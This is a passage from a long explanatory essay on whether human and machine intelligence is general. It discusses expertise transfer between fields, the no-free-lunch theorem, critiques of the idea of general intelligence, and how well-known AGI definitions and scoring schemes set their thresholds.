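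Dividing by 0.36 also magnifies the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for fathers runs from about −2.9 to +2.9 points, so a benefit as large as the Swedish one is still possible. For mothers, the lower end of the interval is about −1.6, which just excludes a benefit that large. The Dutch study is stronger evidence that selection explains much of the apparent advantage than that a doctor in the family makes no difference. Nearly everyone in the Netherlands also gets good care, so a doctor's parents have less to gain from her advice.

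This evidence makes medical school an unlikely source of a doctor's competence in daily life. If several years of medical training have so little effect on how people look after themselves, they probably don't do much for how people plan a journey or manage their money. The doctor probably had most of that competence before her training, as the physicist and the mechanic did before theirs. None of this reflects badly on doctors' ability to learn, since a doctor who never exercises still knows what exercise does.

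### Physicists who became biologists

Some people do master a second field. Max Delbrück trained in Germany as a theoretical physicist and became interested in biology after hearing a lecture by Niels Bohr in 1932. When a virus attacks a colony of bacteria, a few survive and pass on their resistance. In 1943 Delbrück and Salvador Luria, who had trained as a doctor, settled the important question of whether contact with the virus causes this resistance or a few bacteria had already become resistant by chance mutation.

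Luria and Delbrück grew many separate cultures and exposed each to the virus. If contact caused the resistance, every culture should have had about the same number of survivors, with small differences due to chance. If mutations came first, a culture in which one happened early would contain many resistant descendants, while most cultures would contain few or none. The numbers varied widely, so the mutations came first. Delbrück worked out the mathematics, and he and Luria later shared a Nobel Prize with Alfred Hershey.

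Delbrück is about as good an example as there is for the argument from experts. But eleven years passed between Bohr's lecture and the experiment with Luria, roughly as long as it takes to train a doctor, and his contribution drew on mathematics he already knew. His career shows that a physicist can master biology given many years to learn and useful prior knowledge, but it doesn't show how many physicists could do the same.

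We can't estimate an expert's chances of succeeding in a new field from success stories alone, however many we collect. Suppose five physicists became famous biologists. They might be five of the ten who tried, or five of ten thousand. Few people write biographies of those who went back to physics or left science, so we would need a record of everyone who attempted the move.

In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. The researchers measured the distance between subjects on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing the words in published abstracts. The average move covered a distance of about 0.3, roughly that between physics and astronomy. The distance from psychology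 to neuroscience was 0.64.

After allowing for grades and other differences, the average move lowered an applicant's chance of admission from about 15% to 14.2%. Students who got in and changed subject published as much as their classmates and were cited as often, but they were slower or less likely to finish. Their rate of graduating at any given time was 10.7% lower, so if 30% of the other students still enrolled graduated in a given year, about 27% of those who had changed subject would.

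That is a fairly small drop, and it could be smaller still, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%. Most of these moves were between similar subjects, though. If the same model holds for less similar ones, a move from psychology to neuroscience would lower the rate of graduating by about 21%, and medicine and physics may well be further apart than those two. Admissions committees had also turned away most of the applicants, presumably including many who would have struggled, so Xiang and colleagues point out that the true drop may be larger than their estimate. They also caution that people who change subject may differ from those who don't in ways that affect whether they finish, such as a taste for novelty.

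### The pivot penalty

Established researchers lose more by changing fields. Ryan Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, analysed millions of scientific papers and patents. To measure how far a scientist had moved, they compared the journals cited in her new paper with those cited in her earlier work. The distance is 1 minus the *cosine similarity* of the two lists, a standard measure of how closely two sets of proportions match. It is 0 if she cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if the lists have no journal in common. A scientist who used to cite journals A and B equally, and now cites B and C equally, has moved 0.5.

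Hill and colleagues counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers by researchers who had hardly moved, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of papers by those who had moved furthest. This gap appeared in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades. It also appeared when events such as the COVID-19 pandemic pushed researchers into new work, so it is less likely that the whole gap comes from weaker researchers choosing to move.

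*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of an earlier version of the paper, praised the paper's data but questioned its use of journals rather than fields to measure distance. A chemist who starts citing different chemistry journals hasn't necessarily changed fields. The review also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty. If papers by newcomers take longer to attract notice, early citation counts will undervalue them.

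Even if it were measured perfectly, the penalty would be a poor measure of the ability to learn. A newcomer can understand a field thoroughly and still not write a paper that ranks in the top 5% or so by citations. Citations also depend on reputation and contacts, which newcomers have left behind in their old fields. And the largest penalties go to people who have had the least time to learn, because once a researcher has published several papers in a new field, those papers become part of her earlier work and her next paper there no longer counts as a large move.

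A better study would follow people who changed fields and stayed, and compare their tenth papers in the new field with the tenth papers of people who started there. If the gap had closed by then, the penalty would mostly reflect the time it takes to learn. If a gap remained, some newcomers might have reached a limit on what they could learn, or might still lack the contacts they would have made as students. Hill and colleagues' results do show that an excellent record in one field does not guarantee excellent work when someone first enters another.

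### Experts at the racetrack

Doctors and physicists have both high test scores and difficult skills. Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker looked among gamblers for people who had acquired such skills without the high scores. In *A Day at the Races* (1986), they studied 30 men who had been going to harness races for years. The men had to use information about the horses' past races to predict which horses would have the lowest odds by the start. Fourteen did this so well that Ceci and Liker classed them as experts, and the other 16 did much worse.

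The researchers then had each man set the odds for 50 imaginary contests between two horses, and worked out statistically how he had combined the information. The experts judged facts in light of one another rather than just adding up good and bad points. For example, a slow time might matter less to them if the horse had been forced to run wide around the bends, and how much less might depend on the track and the other horses. Yet the experts and non-experts both had an average IQ of about 100. Some experts with scores in the 80s reasoned in more complicated ways than non-experts with far higher scores.

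Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry replied in 1988 that the evidence was too weak to show that intelligence made no difference. With 14 experts, a correlation of zero between IQ and skill would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.53 to 0.53, so the true relationship could be as strong as the one between test scores and success in job training. The men had also chosen to spend years at the races, and people who found the form guides confusing had probably chosen other pastimes. Odds also depend on how other people bet, so a man could predict them very well without being able to pick winners.

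These objections weaken the claim that IQ is irrelevant to handicapping. They do much less to weaken the more modest claim that people with average or below-average IQ scores can become very good at something complicated, since a few clear cases are enough to establish it. The modest claim is the one that matters to the argument from experts, which requires only a shared capacity to learn. But the racetrack experts were self-selected enthusiasts with years of practice, and nobody tested whether they could learn physics. The 16 non-experts also had years of practice, so practice alone was evidently not enough to make someone an expert.

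### Epistemic trespassing

An expert who enters a new field may also fail to notice how little she knows about it. In his 2019 paper "Epistemic Trespassing", the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes trespassers as people who are competent in one field and pass judgment on questions in another where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for various illnesses, including cancer.

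Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron reported in 1976 that 100 terminally ill cancer patients who took vitamin C had lived much longer than 1,000 similar patients who did not. Cameron had treated the 100, and the researchers took the others from old hospital records instead of assigning patients at random, so the groups could have differed in many ways besides the vitamin. Pauling continued to recommend vitamin C even after doctors at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit in randomised trials of high doses by mouth.

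Ballantyne thinks judging a question well takes both the relevant evidence and the skill to interpret it. An expert who trespasses on another field may lack either or both. A physicist who reads about a single drug trial may understand the statistics better than many doctors, but not know that four other trials failed. A lawyer could read all five reports and be unable to tell which were any good. Trespassing is sometimes hard to avoid, because many questions belong to more than one field. Whether to close schools in an epidemic, for example, depends on medicine, economics and education, and hardly anyone is expert in all three.

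These cases are failures of *calibration*, the match between how confident a person is and how often she is right. When a well-calibrated person feels 90% sure of her answers, about 90% of them are correct. Suppose two doctors each answer 100 physics questions and get 60 right, but the first felt 90% sure of each answer and the second felt 60% sure. They know the same amount of physics, but only the second is well calibrated. These results don't show which doctor would learn more from a physics course.

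Feeling like an expert can make people worse at judging what they know. Stavri Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning (2015) found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about personal finance were more likely to claim they recognised financial terms that the researchers had invented. In another experiment, an easy geography quiz made people feel knowledgeable about geography and more likely to say they had heard of towns that don't exist. Both experiments tested people on a subject they felt they knew, so they don't directly show that expertise in medicine makes anyone overconfident about physics. But they suggest that confidence about a particular fact can come from a general feeling of knowing the subject, without any memory of the fact.

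Poor calibration can still hinder learning, because someone who thinks she already understands a subject has little reason to study it. But the argument from experts is about whether she could learn it if she tried. Pauling could certainly learn new fields. He trained as a chemist, but in 1949 he and his colleagues traced sickle-cell anaemia to an abnormal form of haemoglobin, one of the founding discoveries of molecular medicine. His mistakes about vitamin C came decades later, so they are poor evidence that he couldn't have learned how to run a clinical trial.

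## Whether human intelligence is general at all

In the argument from experts, people are the clearest example of general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, deny that people have general intelligence at all. On their view, a doctor who learns physics has only moved between two subjects that suit human brains, and far more subjects don't suit them.

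Goldfeder and colleagues think people wrongly conclude that human intelligence is general, and do so in two ways. Some point to the range of things an educated adult can already do, such as planning, moving around and recognising objects. Others point out that people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. These arguments correspond roughly to the competence view and the learning view. Goldfeder and colleagues object that both define generality by what humans do and then conclude that humans have it.

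On one account, evolution made people very good at the skills survival required, and quick to learn similar ones. We don't notice how specialised these abilities are, because we judge difficulty with the same brains. Walking across a cluttered room feels easier than playing chess, but engineers found it much easier to build machines that play chess.

### Good at chess, for a human

Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, but it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that beats him. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun said on a podcast that people lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. With about 30 legal moves at every turn, looking two moves ahead for each side means considering 30^4, or 810,000,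 sequences.

The example shows that people are limited in how *well* they can play chess, but generality is about how many domains a learner can enter. Carlsen did learn chess, and people invented the game too recently for evolution to have prepared anyone for it. Some blind people even learn to find obstacles by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. This is a modest form of echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues mention as something animals do and people can't do at a high level.

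A commenter on the LessWrong post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* points out that evolution had no time to prepare people for chemical engineering or programming. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer, probably correctly, that programming relies on much older abilities, such as language and planning. But if a few old abilities can combine to produce programming, surgery and physics, then evolution prepared us for a very wide range of tasks.

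Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and Elon Musk agreed. A universal intelligence would act well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis claims only that the brain, like a Turing machine, could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also finds it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess.

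Hassabis is clearly right in the sense that a patient person with pencil, paper and a list of instructions can carry out the steps of any program, including one that plays chess better than Carlsen. But at one minute for each of those 810,000 sequences, eight hours a day, that person would need more than four and a half years to choose a move. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their time, memory and attention are finite.

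Hassabis's claim is about what brains can do in theory, which again raises the question of how much time a learner is allowed. With unlimited time, no test could show that a person can't learn something, because she might have succeeded after the test ended. So the claim doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular doctor could learn physics.

People can learn only a sliver of all possible rules, but this matters less than it seems to, because nearly all the others have no pattern. Suppose a doctor decides whether to treat patients on the basis of 40 yes-or-no symptoms. There are about 1.1 trillion combinations of symptoms, and 2 to the power of 1.1 trillion possible rules for deciding whom to treat. To learn almost any of these rules, the doctor would have to memorise about a trillion separate answers. No doctor can do that, but such a rule contains nothing to understand anyway. Counting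 the rules therefore shows that no finite learner is universal, which Hassabis accepts, but not that people are narrow compared with other possible learners.

### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. According to the theorem, all learning methods do equally well on average over every possible problem. François Chollet had already used it to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in an essay quoted by Mind Matters (2018).

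Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, it looks bright or dull, and it either reeks or doesn't, so there are eight kinds of bowl. Suppose someone has tried six kinds, none of them tasty, and has to predict whether the other two are. If every possible answer is equally likely, her predictions will do no better than anyone else's:

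| Truth about the two untried kinds | Correct if she predicts "neither is tasty" | Correct if she predicts "both are tasty" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 2 | 0 |
| Only the first is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Both are tasty | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Someone who predicts that just one of the two is tasty also gets one right on average. So every learner averages 50%, whether she expects the future to resemble the past or expects the opposite.

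The result depends entirely on treating the four possibilities as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming learning is impossible, since however many bowls she tries, she still has only a 50% chance of guessing right about the next kind. In a world like that, a doctor could see a thousand patients recover on a drug and learn nothing about a patient who differed from them only in age.

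The outcome changes if at most one of the three features affects whether a bowl is tasty. That leaves eight possible rules: all bowls are tasty, none are, or one feature determines which are, in either direction. The six bowls she tried must include hot and cold ones, bright and dull ones, and ones that reek and ones that don't. If one feature determined which bowls are tasty, at least one of the six would have been, but none was. The only remaining rule is that no bowl is tasty, so a learner who expects simple rules will judge both untried kinds correctly.

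The same learner would do badly if the true rule were a strange one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this weaker version of the theorem, that every method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. That rules out a universal learner, but not one that does well at almost everything it will meet in our world. Wolpert himself, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), derives a formula in which a learner's performance depends on how well it matches the problems that occur.

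Whether one learner could match many real problems depends on how much those problems have in common. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real problems have a lot in common because real data tend to be simple. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A very short program can produce a million zeros, but a random string almost always needs a program about as long as itself. Fewer than one in 500,000 random strings can be compressed by 20 bits or more, while real datasets can usually be compressed by far more than that.

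Goldblum and colleagues then tested a kind of neural network designed for images. They gave it tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and web page clicks, turning each column into a pixel. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same object, but neighbouring columns in a table may be unrelated, so the network's design should have been a handicap. It still made good predictions about cases it had not seen, and the researchers could explain most of its success by its tendency to learn simple rules.

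They trained the network from scratch on each table, so no knowledge carried over from photographs or other tables. The same way of learning worked for all of them. The argument from experts depends on something similar, that the doctor's way of learning works for physics even if her medical knowledge doesn't help. But every table recorded something people had thought worth predicting. So the experiment can't show how the network would do on problems nobody has thought of, which are the ones Goldfeder and colleagues think we overlook.

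Their other argument against generality is that a system with finite energy, divided among infinitely many tasks, would have almost none for each. This is a good objection to a machine that must already be able to do everything, but not to one that learns each task as the need arises, just as a doctor puts no effort into physics until she starts studying it. They also expect a system that folds only proteins to do it better than one that folds both proteins and laundry. They may be right, but a general learner could use the specialised program, as Byrnes suggested an AGI might do with AlphaFold.

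### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't.

No person comes close to meeting this definition. Carlsen surpassed everyone else at chess, but he could not also do so at surgery, plumbing and the violin. A machine that met the definition could learn to be a better doctor, physicist and mechanic than any human, and most people would call that machine general. Goldfeder and colleagues object to the word "general", but they propose a very demanding form of the learning view.

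If human intelligence is not general, a learning test should include tasks that people find unnatural, such as finding a pattern that involves 40 columns of numbers at once, which few people could hold in mind. The tester also shouldn't treat human performance as the top of the scale. If human intelligence is general, as Hassabis argues, subjects that people can learn are a reasonable sample of what a general learner should manage, but the tester still has to limit the resources a system can use to learn them.

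### A few ideas or many patterns

How people learn is a separate matter from the range of subjects they can learn. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes intelligence as doing "more with less", which means solving many problems with a few ideas that are easy to adapt. One of its examples is the inverse square law, by which doubling the distance from a source cuts its effect to a quarter. The law applies to gravity, electric forces, light and sound. A doctor who knows that standing twice as far from an X-ray source cuts her dose to a quarter already understands part of how gravity works.

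A pocket calculator contains many efficient methods for arithmetic, but it can't adapt any of them to a new kind of problem. Krakauer and colleagues argue that a mathematician is therefore not just a vast collection of calculators, which would only do "more with more". They also emphasise how quickly people learn from instruction. In one experiment they describe, people and monkeys had to learn which of two sets of arbitrary pairings between symbols currently applied. Both could learn this by long trial and error, and developed similar patterns of brain activity as they did. But people could also develop the pattern within minutes if someone explained the task.

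On this view, a learning test should measure how much instruction the learner needed. A student who understands electric forces after reading one page on gravity shows more intelligence than one who needs a thousand worked examples of each, even if both get the same mark.

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, objects that this standard would exclude most intelligent human behaviour. His evidence that experts mostly accumulate narrow patterns includes the people who failed to connect the fortress with the tumour and the neurologists who misdiagnosed heart patients. An expert may seem flexible only because she has seen so many cases that what looks new to an observer is familiar to her.

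Kilov's most striking example is Garry Kasparov, who in 1998 organised a tournament in which players teamed up with computers. A month earlier he had beaten one of his opponents 4–0, but when computers handled the tactics for both of them, he only drew 3–3. Kilov concludes that Kasparov's superiority came mostly from recognising patterns and calculating quickly. Ten games is a small sample, but the change is in the direction Kilov would expect.

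Kilov accepts that scientists sometimes reuse a deep idea, as with the inverse square law, but he suspects that those who do it repeatedly may just be lucky. If 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, he says, about ten will get at least 15 heads, and an observer might credit them with a special technique. The correct figure is about 207, which helps his case. Luck may well explain who discovers a unifying idea, but it doesn't affect how useful the idea is afterwards. A student can apply the inverse square law to both gravity and light however Newton discovered it.

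From his account of experts, Kilov draws a conclusion about machines:

1. Human experts are intelligent.
2. Their expertise consists mostly of narrow patterns, with few unifying principles.
3. So intelligence doesn't require unifying principles.
4. So, to be consistent, we should accept that a system made of millions of specialised modules could have general intelligence.

He calls such a system an "archipelago of experts". One module might diagnose retinal diseases, another manage a supply chain, and a third read contracts.

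His argument is effective against Krakauer and colleagues to the extent that they require experts to reason by analogy, since many good surgeons would fail that requirement. It is less effective against their claims about instruction, because a person who learns a task from one sentence is doing a lot with very little information, even if she never notices the analogy between a fortress and a tumour.

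The step from (3) to (4) is also weaker than it looks, because a skill can be narrow even if the capacity that acquired it isn't. A key opens only one lock, but a locksmith can cut keys for other locks. Kilov's archipelago, like a fixed set of keys, might cover every current domain and still be useless in a new one. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggests that people have something like a "skill acquisition module", which isn't generally intelligent by itself but produces specialised modules for particular domains. If so, experts could have the narrow skills that Kilov describes and still be general learners.

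People with much the same brains have become surgeons, programmers and chess masters. This is evidence that the capacity behind human expertise is broad, even though each person usually mastered only one of these fields. One person's narrow expertise doesn't show this, because a locksmith who can cut one type of key might be unable to cut any other.

Kilov's comparison also treats a single expert as equivalent to an archipelago of millions of modules. An expert is more like one module, or perhaps a few, and only humanity as a whole resembles the archipelago. We call an individual doctor generally intelligent, and would have done so if she had never studied medicine. Her expertise therefore can't be why we call her that, and consistency doesn't require us to call a machine generally intelligent when it has nothing but expertise. A machine made of modules might still count as general on the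 competence view if the modules together also covered ordinary competence.

Kilov's description of an archipelago fits both a system that builds its own new modules and one that needs engineers to build them. A learning test would distinguish the two. The tester would choose a domain that none of the existing modules covered. If the system built a module for it with no more help than a student gets, it would pass, and a defender of the learning view could call it general. If engineers had to build the module, the system would fail, because the engineers would have done the learning.

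### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that we can rank minds on a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. But there are a great many goals and environments, and no correct way to weigh them against each other.

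Suppose one system scores 90 for language and 30 for handling objects, while another scores 60 and 70. If both abilities count equally, the second system wins 65 to 60. If language counts three times as much, the first wins 75 to 62.5. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any choice of weights would be arbitrary, and that the usual choice favours whatever people are good at. They point out that apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling, and that nearly all human plans would fail in the deep sea.

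They call a mind *familiar* to the extent that it works or behaves like ours, and *strange* to the extent that it doesn't. They expect AI to be strange, with superhuman abilities but also mistakes that almost no person would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. They don't think such mistakes prove that a system is unintelligent, any more than optical illusions prove that people are. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that when image classifiers seem to make absurd errors, they are often responding consistently to features that people can't see.

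Some systems can be compared even without a single scale. If one system can learn everything another can and more, it is more general no matter how different abilities are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Their argument applies mainly to systems with different strengths, where a claim that one is 10% more intelligent would depend on the choice of weights.

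For a learning test, this means that a list of what a system learned, and how quickly, is more informative than a total score, and that a tester can't draw broad conclusions from one task. Language models can beat the average person on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that such tests reflect wider abilities, at best, only in humans. The same may be true of learning tests. Among Stake's pupils, success at learning one task at least weakly predicted success at the next, but a tester can't assume even that about a strange intelligence without testing it on several unrelated domains.

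## Definitions that require everything an ordinary person can do

There may be no correct way to weigh a machine's strengths against its weaknesses. A definition of AGI can avoid this problem by setting a minimum score for every task. If the minimum is 50, a machine that scores 90 for language and 30 for handling objects fails, whichever ability matters more. The doctor example suggests where to set the minimum. A doctor has medical skill on top of ordinary competence, so perhaps an AGI should be able to do everything a typical person can do, and something more.

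This is a superset definition, and people easily confuse it with two other requirements. For any task t, let S(t) be the system's score, M(t) the median person's score and B(t) the score of the best human at that task.

- **Typical-person floor:** S(t) ≥ M(t) for every task t.
- **Superset definition:** S(t) ≥ M(t) for every task t, and the system also has some ability that a typical person lacks.
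- **Best-human standard:** S(t) ≥ B(t) for every task t.

The median person can't translate Hungarian or read an X-ray, so M(t) is close to zero for most specialised tasks. The minimum requirement is therefore ordinary competence.

For a machine, the superset definition adds very little to the floor of ordinary human abilities unless it names the extra ability. Computers have been faster than people at arithmetic since the 1940s, so any machine that reached the floor would already do something better than a typical person. The definition adds more if the extra ability is a doctor's expertise or the ability to learn any profession. In the second case, an AGI would need ordinary competence from the start but could learn the rest, which combines the competence view with the learning view.

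### How "a human" comes to mean every human

"An AGI can do anything a human can do" sounds like the typical-person floor, but "a human" is ambiguous. When someone says that a human can hold her breath for a minute, she means a typical person, and the world record doesn't matter. In "anything a human can do", the same words can mean any human at all, and then the reasoning runs:

1. An AGI can do anything a human can do.
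2. Einstein was a human, and he worked out the general theory of relativity.
3. So an AGI can do work of that kind.

Comparing AI models with the best person at each task leads to the best-human standard, although nobody decided to adopt it. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* calls this an accidental sleight of hand. People present AGI as a human-level milestone, then call it distant because AI models miss a threshold that almost no humans reach either.

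Sometimes the standard shifts from ordinary to expert ability within one sentence. The 2025 blog post *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* quotes a prediction by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, of a model that could match a human at everything, and do so "at the level of a Nobel laureate" in many fields. Matching a human sounds ordinary, but hardly anyone reaches a Nobel laureate's level in even one field.

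Other writers openly use the best humans as the standard. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, part of the online essay Keep the Future Human, defines "full" AGI as performing essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. It says that no human has this kind of intelligence, and compares it to the ten most capable people you can think of, combined into one. It also says there is no single "human level", because people differ so much at each kind of work. The definition is clear, but the doctor and the physicist both fall far short of it, so it can't describe what they have in common.

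### Where well-known definitions stand

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at *most* economically valuable work, so a system could qualify by doing 60% of that work better than people even if it were hopeless at the other 40%. The charter also doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform. If they are people who already do the work for a living, the bar is far above the typical person's level. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 put less weight on AGI than the charter did.

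Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade systems by percentile instead of setting a single threshold. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" AGI the 90th, and an "Exceptional" AGI the 99th, while a "Superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. Below these is "Emerging" AGI, which is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Morris and her colleagues placed ChatGPT at this level in September 2023, although they thought it was already Competent at short essays and simple programming.

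These levels are stricter than they look because they compare a system only with "skilled" adults. Morris and colleagues would compare its written English only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. By the same rule, a tester would compare its Hungarian translations with those of people who know Hungarian. A machine that was Competent at most tasks on a long list of professional skills would be a middling lawyer, accountant and translator all at once, which no person is. If the list held mostly everyday tasks, many people would qualify. Morris and colleagues leave the list for others to draw up.

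"Levels of AGI" rates programs by comparing them with skilled adults, but it seems to change the comparison in one case. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because the program's pictures are better than most people could draw. Most people can't draw well, so this compares the program with typical adults.

Burnell and colleagues come closer to setting the minimum at what a typical person can do. They propose giving the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, then plotting each system's position on ten cognitive faculties. They describe one profile that is above the human median on every faculty, and another at the 99th percentile on every faculty, which is nearer to a standard based on the best humans.

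Hendrycks and colleagues score ten abilities out of ten points each, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. In 2025 they published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and the much newer GPT-5:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
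| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are out of date, since several generations of models have followed. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two scores in August 2026.

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition refers to a well-educated adult, but most such adults could not get a perfect score on the test. The sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. The researchers acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the test, not just someone with a degree.

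The total is an average of ten scores, so a system could reach 90% with a zero for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a measure that falls between an average and a floor. It uses the generalised mean of the n scores s₁ to sₙ:

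generalised mean = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for p between −1 and 1. On an earlier version of the scores, this lowers GPT-5 from an ordinary average of 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

A measure like this depends heavily on the weakest ability. Suppose GPT-5 had scored 30% on long-term memory storage instead of zero. On the scores in the table, its ordinary average would have risen only from 57% to 60%, but its mean at p = −1 would have jumped from zero to about 49%. The jump makes sense if poor memory was limiting everything else GPT-5 did, but it greatly exaggerates the improvement if memory was just one ability among ten.

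The definitions compare as follows:

| Definition | Whom the system must match | On which tasks | Nearest requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Humans, unspecified | Most economically valuable work | A high bar with no floor |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent level | The median adult who has the skill | Most cognitive tasks | Above the typical-person floor, with exceptions |
| Burnell and colleagues, median profile | The median adult with a secondary education | All ten faculties | Typical-person floor |
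| Hendrycks and colleagues | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | Ten abilities, averaged | Above the typical-person floor, but only at 100% |
| Keep the Future Human | Top experts | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Best-human standard |

### Who would pass

Half of all people are at or above the median on any one ability, but only one in 11 would be at or above it on all ten if scores followed bell curves and every pair of abilities correlated at 0.5. That correlation is not far from reality, since the general component in Carroll's re-analysis accounted for around 40% of people's differences, which would correspond to correlations of about 0.4.

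In the proof, each ability is the sum of a general part, G, which is the same for all ten of a person's abilities, and a specific part, E, which differs from one ability to the next. Every part is an independent draw from the same bell curve centred on zero. G therefore supplies half the variance of each ability, so any two abilities correlate at 0.5.

A person is above the median on an ability when G + E is greater than zero, which means E is greater than −G. To be above the median on all ten abilities, she needs all ten of her Es to be greater than −G. The bell curve is symmetrical, so −G is also a random draw from it. Her ten Es and −G are therefore eleven independent draws from the same curve, and she succeeds if −G is the smallest. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so her chance is 1/11. With N abilities, it is 1/(N + 1).

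If the abilities were unrelated, her chance would be (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024. If they correlated perfectly, it would be 1/2.

By symmetry, only 1/11 of people are at or below the median on all ten. Burnell and colleagues interpret a system whose profile is above the median on every faculty as matching at least 50% of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but a system only just above the median on each would match about 9% of people on all ten at once. A system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would match at least 90% of people on all ten, because at most 10% of people are in the top 1% on at least one.

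A definition that requires only everyday tasks could still exclude most people. Suppose a test has 100 such tasks, each of which 95% of people can do. If failures were independent, the share of people who could do all 100 would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. For half of people to pass, about 99.3% would have to succeed at each task. Real failures cluster, because someone who can't read will fail many tasks, so the true share would be higher. But a typical person would still fail about five tasks, unless a small group of people accounted for most of the failures.

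Many more people would pass the same test if it allowed a few failures. With a pass mark of 90 tasks out of 100, about 99% would pass. Morris and colleagues decline to set a percentage, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%, because individual people are also inconsistent and still generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues similarly ask for "almost all" human cognitive tasks. However, a pass mark does not depend on *which* tasks a system fails, so a machine that is bad at crosswords and card games could get the same score as one that cannot tell when somebody needs an ambulance.

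Many people whose general intelligence nobody doubts would fail a strict floor. A blind doctor would lose the ten points that Hendrycks and colleagues give for visual processing, and some of the points for visual working memory. She could still answer one of their sample questions, about whether the refrigerator is to the left or right of someone facing the kitchen window. A patient with severe amnesia would lose the ten points for long-term memory storage. Neither could score much above 90%, which is too low to meet the paper's definition of AGI.

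Autism raises a difficulty for the learning view as well. The LessWrong post *Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence* points out that people with mild autism may have impaired social skills and still be general intelligences, and that their general intelligence is not enough to remove the impairment. If so, a person can be generally intelligent and yet unable to *learn* some ordinary skill to a typical level. A definition that required a system only to be able to learn ordinary skills, rather than already have them, would therefore still exclude some people. It would also exclude the blind doctor, who cannot be taught to recognise a face in a photograph.

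If a definition required driving, a physicist who had never learned to drive would fall below the floor in a country where most adults drive. A floor for what she can learn would not exclude her, because she lacks only the training. Morris, Hendrycks and their co-authors leave physical skills out of their definitions, so her inability to drive wouldn't count against her there.

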